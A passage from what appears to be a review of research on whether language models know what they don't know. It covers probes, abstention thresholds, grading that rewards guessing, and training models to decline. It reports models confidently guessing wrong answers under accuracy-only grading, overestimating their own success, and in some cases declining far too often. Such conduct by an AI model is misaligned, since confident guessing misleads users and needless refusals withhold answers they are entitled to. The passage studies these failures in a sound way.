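These entropy probes and ordinary probes trained on right and wrong answers detected errors about equally well on familiar question sets. On unfamiliar sets, the entropy probes did better for every model tested, by 2 to 11 AUROC points. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, whereas a probe trained on correctness may learn which subjects the model is bad at. Neither kind of probe did as well as semantic entropy computed from sampled answers. Because semantic entropy misses errors that the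 model repeats every time, a probe that predicts it should miss them too.

### What the question alone reveals

Seo and colleagues set out to measure how much probes rely on a question's subject. Suppose a model does well on science and badly on history. A probe that has only learned to recognize history questions will predict many of the model's errors, although it has learned nothing about whether the model knows a particular date. A probe can also use the type of question, because a model can often guess correctly when there are two options but not when the question is open. It can also learn which kinds of question have incomplete answer keys. For example, if the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a correct reply of "mathematics" counts as an error.

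To estimate how far such shortcuts go, Seo and colleagues used sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. They gave it only the questions and trained a classifier on its output to predict which ones Llama-3-8B would get right. This classifier had Llama's grades to learn from, but no access to Llama's hidden states. They compared it with a three-layer neural network trained on those hidden states, taken just as the answer begins. The AUROCs were:

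| Question set | Text encoder, question only | Probe on Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short factual questions) | 0.826 | 0.888 |
| ParaRel, subjects kept apart | 0.576 | 0.703 |
| HotpotQA, two-option questions removed | 0.554 | 0.732 |
| Explain (longer answers) | 0.694 | 0.847 |
| Explain, subjects kept apart | 0.619 | 0.686 |

On the original ParaRel, a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.888, but this is not strong evidence of self-knowledge, because a tiny encoder that reads only the question reaches 0.826. When no subject appears in both the training and the test questions, the encoder falls close to chance and the probe falls to 0.703. A model-specific signal remains, but it is much weaker than 0.888 suggests. A 70-billion-parameter Llama showed the same pattern, with its probe falling from 0.899 to 0.687.

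Seo and colleagues subtract the encoder's AUROC from the probe's and attribute the difference to self-awareness. The difference is 6 points on the original ParaRel and 13 with subjects kept apart. This method assumes that the two contributions add up, which isn't necessarily true of AUROCs. The encoder scores 0.826 on the original, which leaves 17 points of room for improvement, and 0.576 with subjects kept apart, which leaves 42. The probe closes 35% of the gap in the first case and 30% in the second, so the apparent doubling of self-awareness may be an artifact of the scale.

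The subtraction also assumes that sBERT captures everything about the question that Llama does, and nothing about what Llama knows. If Llama represents a person's obscurity and sBERT doesn't, the remainder includes some information about the question and is too large. If sBERT does represent it, the subtraction removes information that a self-aware model might properly use, since obscurity is one reason a model lacks an answer. The remainder is therefore a rough estimate that could be too large or too small.

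Seo and colleagues tested a much simpler signal than the probe, which takes thousands of inputs. They told Llama-3-8B to answer in one word and averaged its highest probabilities for the start of the answer. With ParaRel's subjects kept apart, this average had an AUROC of 0.731, better than the probe's. Combining the two gave 0.761.

### Whether self-assessment has to be trained

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, argue that asking a model how confident it is doesn't work well enough as a way to get at any signal inside it. They tested models on MMLU questions with the answer options removed. When they prompted the models for their confidence, calibration was poor and didn't improve as the models got stronger.

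They then graded about 20,000 answers from six models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, drawing on 16 datasets, and compared ways of learning from the grades. One was an ordinary probe on the last layer. Another was LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and so can change the hidden states. LoRA worked best when the training also included a prompt asking the model whether the answer was correct. Around 1,000 graded answers gave most of the benefit. The ordinary probe beat prompting on multiple-choice questions but wasn't enough for good results on open questions.

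Kapoor and colleagues also asked what this training teaches. They compare the task to predicting the mistakes of a friend, Alice, who speaks many languages with varying success. Someone who speaks only English could do it by recognizing the language and checking a record of her past errors, while someone who had learned the languages could judge the sentence itself. To test which of these the model learns to do, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, so only the question could help predict the grade. The resulting model did about as well as the ordinary probe but significantly worse than one trained on the real answers, so the full method learns to judge answers as well as questions.

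That still isn't self-knowledge in any strong sense, because a trained Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than a trained LLaMA-2 7B predicted its own. General-purpose text encoders, including sBERT, did about as well as the ordinary probes. This comparison may slightly understate how well probes can do, because Kapoor and colleagues used only the last layer. In Azaria and Mitchell's main test, for both models, the last layer was the worst of the five they tried.

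Mistral's advantage is compatible with the six-point difference in P(IK) that Kadavath and colleagues found, because a model can have a little private information about its own abilities and still be worse than another model at judging its own answers. The "must" in Kapoor and colleagues' title may be too strong, because their prompts gave no worked examples of judging an answer. Kadavath and colleagues got reasonable calibration without extra training by putting 20 examples in the prompt.

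### Recall or truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, which is only sometimes a guide to truth. For example, "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" appear together many times in training text. That association helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of", but it can also lead the model to write that he was born there. If the internal process is much the same for correct and incorrect answers, it will be hard to distinguish them with a probe.

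They turned 12,293 facts from Wikidata, a public database, into sentences for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to complete. For each wrong completion, they blocked the model's later processing from drawing on the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they classed the error as associated, meaning it depended heavily on what the model had learned about the subject. Otherwise they classed it as unassociated. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

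Existing detectors separated Llama's unassociated errors from right answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but the range for associated errors was 0.48 to 0.69. Associated errors are also more common on subjects people are more likely to ask about. They made up about 1% of Llama's errors on the least popular subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views, and 29% on the most popular.

Some of this overlap comes from the definition. Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors as wrong answers that depend on the subject at least as strongly as a typical right answer does, so any detector that looks for weak dependence will miss them. They acknowledge this for the blocked connection, but they also ran separate experiments in which they corrupted the hidden states at the subject's name and at the last word of the prompt. Those changes also affected right answers and associated errors in similar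 ways.

"Recall, not truth" is a good description of why detectors fail on these errors, but it may be too strong as a general rule. Tan and colleagues' probes did worse on errors that a model repeats every time, but still scored well above chance on them. Many of those errors presumably come from learned associations too, though neither study checked how much the two kinds of error overlap.

### Whether the model uses the signal

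A hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect what the model writes, so even a perfect probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. To test that, researchers have to change the model's internal workings and observe its behavior. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* for the choice between answering and declining.

One study compared a model's scores for possible first words of its reply. It defined a margin as the highest score for any word that would begin an answer, minus the highest score for any word that would begin a reply like "I don't know". A positive margin favors answering, and the margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Across ten post-trained models and three question sets, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was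 still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable dial to each component of the model. They tuned all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They did this first with added pressure to turn every dial up, then with pressure to turn every dial down. They counted a component as part of the circuit if its dial resisted the pressure. These made up about 5% of the components in a typical model. Those that favored answering tended to come in earlier layers than those that favored declining, which were often too weak to reverse the decision.

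Altering these components confirmed that they affect whether a model answers or declines. Removing the ones that favor declining flipped 17.1% of decisions from declining to answering, and 7.8% from answering to declining. Strengthening them by up to three times made the models decline more often, but no better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The rate of answering unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, while the rate of declining answerable ones rose from 32.0% to 41.5%.

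Removing the other half of the circuit, the components that favor answering, also made the models answer more often rather than less, and it made them much worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. The average AUROC fell by 0.17, compared with 0.07 when Nguyen and colleagues removed the same number of random components. The components that favor answering evidently do more than push the models toward an answer.

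A small classifier that reads the circuit's components separately made the right choice 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margins. The models therefore contained usable information that their choices didn't fully reflect. Most of this information was about the question or the text supplied with it. The three sets contain questions with no definite answer, passages that lack the answer, and puzzles with a supporting document removed. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, so their experiments don't test whether a model that is about to give the wrong birthplace for Obama has any internal signal of the error that it could use.

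## Letting the model decline to answer

Nguyen and colleagues found that a model can have a usable signal that it should decline and still answer. To avoid a wrong answer, a model has to estimate its chance of being right reasonably well and then act on that estimate. Tests of abstention, or declining to answer, cover both steps at once. The ideal is selective answering, in which a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold.

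### The threshold rule

The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) points on average. This is better than declining only if

p > λ/(1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so guessing is always the better choice.

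Some researchers instead give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t points for declining. The threshold is then t, so a reward of 0.75 for declining should lead to the same decisions as a penalty of 3.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models count only right answers, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that this encourages models to guess. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. A later version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

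The argument has two parts. The first is that base models will make some false statements even if their training text contains none. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a well-calibrated base model's rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

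Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but Kalai and colleagues also argue that developers choose models and training methods by their scores on tests that penalize declining. They reviewed ten popular tests and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" could score lower than an answer with factual errors.

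They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no scoring rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no scoring rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to decline | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told never to decline | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

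When no rule is stated, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models have to answer, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy without a rule came from declining more often.

GPT-5-mini also seems to have declined mostly questions it would have gotten wrong. It was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. Making it answer the rest added only about six right answers per 100 questions overall, or roughly 9% of those it had declined. Some of that difference may come from GPT-5-mini recognizing questions that are hard for any model, a doubt Kadavath and colleagues also raised about P(IK).

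Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state their scoring rule in the question. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, with GPT-5's falling from 0.49 to 0.42. It raised every score when the question stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, and GPT-5's went from 0.18 to 0.30.

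A change in grading can therefore reverse which system looks better. The experiment doesn't show that grading made the models guess in the first place, because it involved no training under either kind of grading. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so tests with no stated rule are closer to everyday use.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, considers the change in scoring necessary but not sufficient, and also wants tests to report how often models decline to answer and how well calibrated they are.

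### Whether models follow a stated rule

Stating the rule helps somewhat. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. With one exception, the four models in the *Nature* study also declined more often as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

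Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether smaller open models respond to the threshold itself or only to the suggestion that they may decline. The main experiment used 12 model versions with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from four model families and three stages of post-training. The prompt stated the threshold and the reward for declining. In half the conditions, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

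These are the percentages of 500 factual questions that the models declined:

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 50%, with added line | 90%, with added line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 19 | 63 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 29 | 50 | 50 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 14 | 38 | 41 |

Adding the line made the models decline far more often, but making the threshold stricter had almost no effect. Without the line, the 12 versions declined slightly less often at the stricter threshold. With it, they already declined 93% of questions at the 50% threshold, which left little room for an increase. The other three models in the table had plenty of room, but their rates barely changed either.

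The models also made many inconsistent decisions. Without the added line, they declined to answer an average of 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one. No fixed estimate of a model's chance of being right could justify both decisions, although the stated threshold might have changed the estimate.

Moon then told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they didn't have to judge it themselves. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but it hardly adjusted to the threshold when it had to judge its own answers.

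The small models' P(True) was still useful for deciding when to decline. In another test, the models always gave an answer, and a program passed it on only if P(True) exceeded the threshold. Moon first adjusted P(True) to match the models' accuracy on similar questions. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the program let through 46%, 17% and 4% of the answers, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those were right. The adjustment didn't always transfer to other kinds of questions. When Moon fitted it on trivia and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the program did worse at the 75% threshold than it would have by declining every question.

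Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to improve a model's decision about whether to answer by changing only the prompt. In the prompt, they asked the model for its confidence, stated the points for each outcome and added five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model declined, they asked again and required a best guess, to check whether declining had prevented an error.

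With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of PopQA questions and got 36% of those wrong. Without special instructions, it got 53% of its answers wrong. The prompt led it to decline 64% of the questions it would have gotten wrong and answer 81% of those it would have gotten right. Simply telling models to say "I don't know" when uncertain had much less predictable results. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%.

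For GPT-5 mini, ranking the answers by stated confidence and keeping the top 56% worked slightly better than the full prompt, but the full prompt worked better than ranking for Llama-3-8B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

GPT-5 mini didn't follow the announced points exactly. If a right answer earns a points, a wrong one loses b and declining earns c, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right is above (b + c)/(a + b). The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining, so the threshold was 70%. A model with accurate estimates that followed this rule would be right on more than 70% of the questions it answered, but GPT-5 mini was right on only about 64%.

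Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs with a version of the prompt that left out the principles. The thresholds below follow from the formula:

| Right / wrong / declining | Threshold | Errors avoided by declining | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | always decline | 78% | 68% |

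GPT-5 mini behaved almost exactly the same when a wrong answer lost 100 points as when it lost 1, though the larger penalty should have made it decline nearly everything. When declining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, declining was always the better choice, but the model still gave 68% of its right answers. It reacts to a large reward for declining, but it doesn't seem to work out the best choice from the numbers.

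Models can also decline too often. In an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues (2026) that Moon cites, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

### Predicting success at tasks

A model faces the same decision when it chooses whether to attempt a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

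In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts, one at a time. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, so accepting was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The models could see how their earlier contracts had turned out.

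Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. It became no better at telling which tasks it could do, but it took fewer risks. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and earned roughly nothing. Even after repeated failures, every model kept predicting an average success rate above 50%.

Barkan and colleagues found that, allowing for some aversion to risk, the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own stated probabilities, so they attribute the poor results to overconfidence rather than bad decisions. This seems to conflict with Moon's finding that models ignore the threshold even when they know the probability. But the contracts always had the same stakes, so Barkan's results don't show whether a model would adjust to a higher penalty. Barkan's models were also mostly larger than Moon's.

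In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and estimated their chance of success after each step. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others, and some did worse. All ten models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

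### Reasoning training

In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues studied more directly how reasoning affects abstention. They combined 20 datasets containing questions that a model should decline, such as those with false premises or missing information. Training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in subjects that the training had covered. As Ravikumar notes, this average comes from only two pairs of models, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary one.

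*AbstentionBench* also mostly tests whether a model recognizes a problem with the question, not whether it recognizes its own limits. Ren and colleagues' newer results on reasoning are more mixed.

Ravikumar describes another result, from SimpleToolHalluBench (2026), a benchmark that checks whether models try to use software tools that aren't available. Reinforcement learning on school maths problems made models do this more often, although the training involved no tools. One plausible explanation is that the training rewarded only right final answers, so the models learned to always produce something.

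### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures guessing with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). It reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

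GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 ran at maximum reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and effort may affect how often a model guesses. Still, the large differences between their results show that leading models respond very differently when they don't know a fact.

A low rate alone isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. EHQ-3000 largely shares this weakness. The rate can also change without any change in what the model knows. In the SimpleQA results above, GPT-5-mini's rate works out to 25% with no rule stated and 98% with an instruction never to decline.

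To tell good judgment from general caution, researchers also need to know how many of the declined questions the model would have gotten right. Zong and colleagues' required guesses show this, but the AA-Omniscience rate doesn't. The test's main index is more informative than the rate because it rewards right answers as well as penalizing wrong ones. A model that declined every question would score zero on the index. When Jackson and colleagues introduced it in 2025, with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, only three of 36 models scored above zero.

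### Training models to abstain

Much of the work on training models to decline goes back to *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had a model answer training questions and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then trained it on the same questions, adding a statement that it was sure if it had been right or unsure if it had been wrong. These labels depend on what the particular model knows, unlike those in SelfAware.

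A model trained to decline more often also withholds some right answers. *Abstain-R1* (2026) cites earlier methods that improved accuracy on the questions a model still answered but lowered its accuracy over all questions.

*Abstain-R1* tries to limit that drawback through its rewards. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. On answerable questions, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" loses 1. On unanswerable questions, "I don't know" earns 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly explains what is missing. The trained model roughly matched much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, on unanswerable questions and still did well on answerable ones.

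These rewards discourage needless refusals, but they also reverse the threshold rule. If the model can tell that a question is answerable, a wild guess always earns more than admitting ignorance. The method therefore teaches a model to recognize questions with missing or contradictory information, but not gaps in its own knowledge.

Moon tried to train the threshold rule directly, teaching OLMo 3 7B to answer trivia questions only when its adjusted P(True) exceeded a stated threshold of 50% or 90%. At a new threshold of 75%, the trained model declined about 95% of the questions that had an adjusted P(True) above 75% and that the original model had gotten right, although the rule called for answering them.

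The trained model's tendency to decline was also easy to disrupt. At the 75% threshold, it answered only 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93%. Training with four thresholds instead of two made the model decline more consistently as the threshold rose, but the same line still undid the effect.

Moon also trained a version of OLMo 3 on another model's labels, and this version chose which questions to answer about as well as the one trained on OLMo 3's own labels. OLMo 3 had apparently learned which questions are generally hard rather than which ones it would itself get wrong. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own labels worked slightly better.
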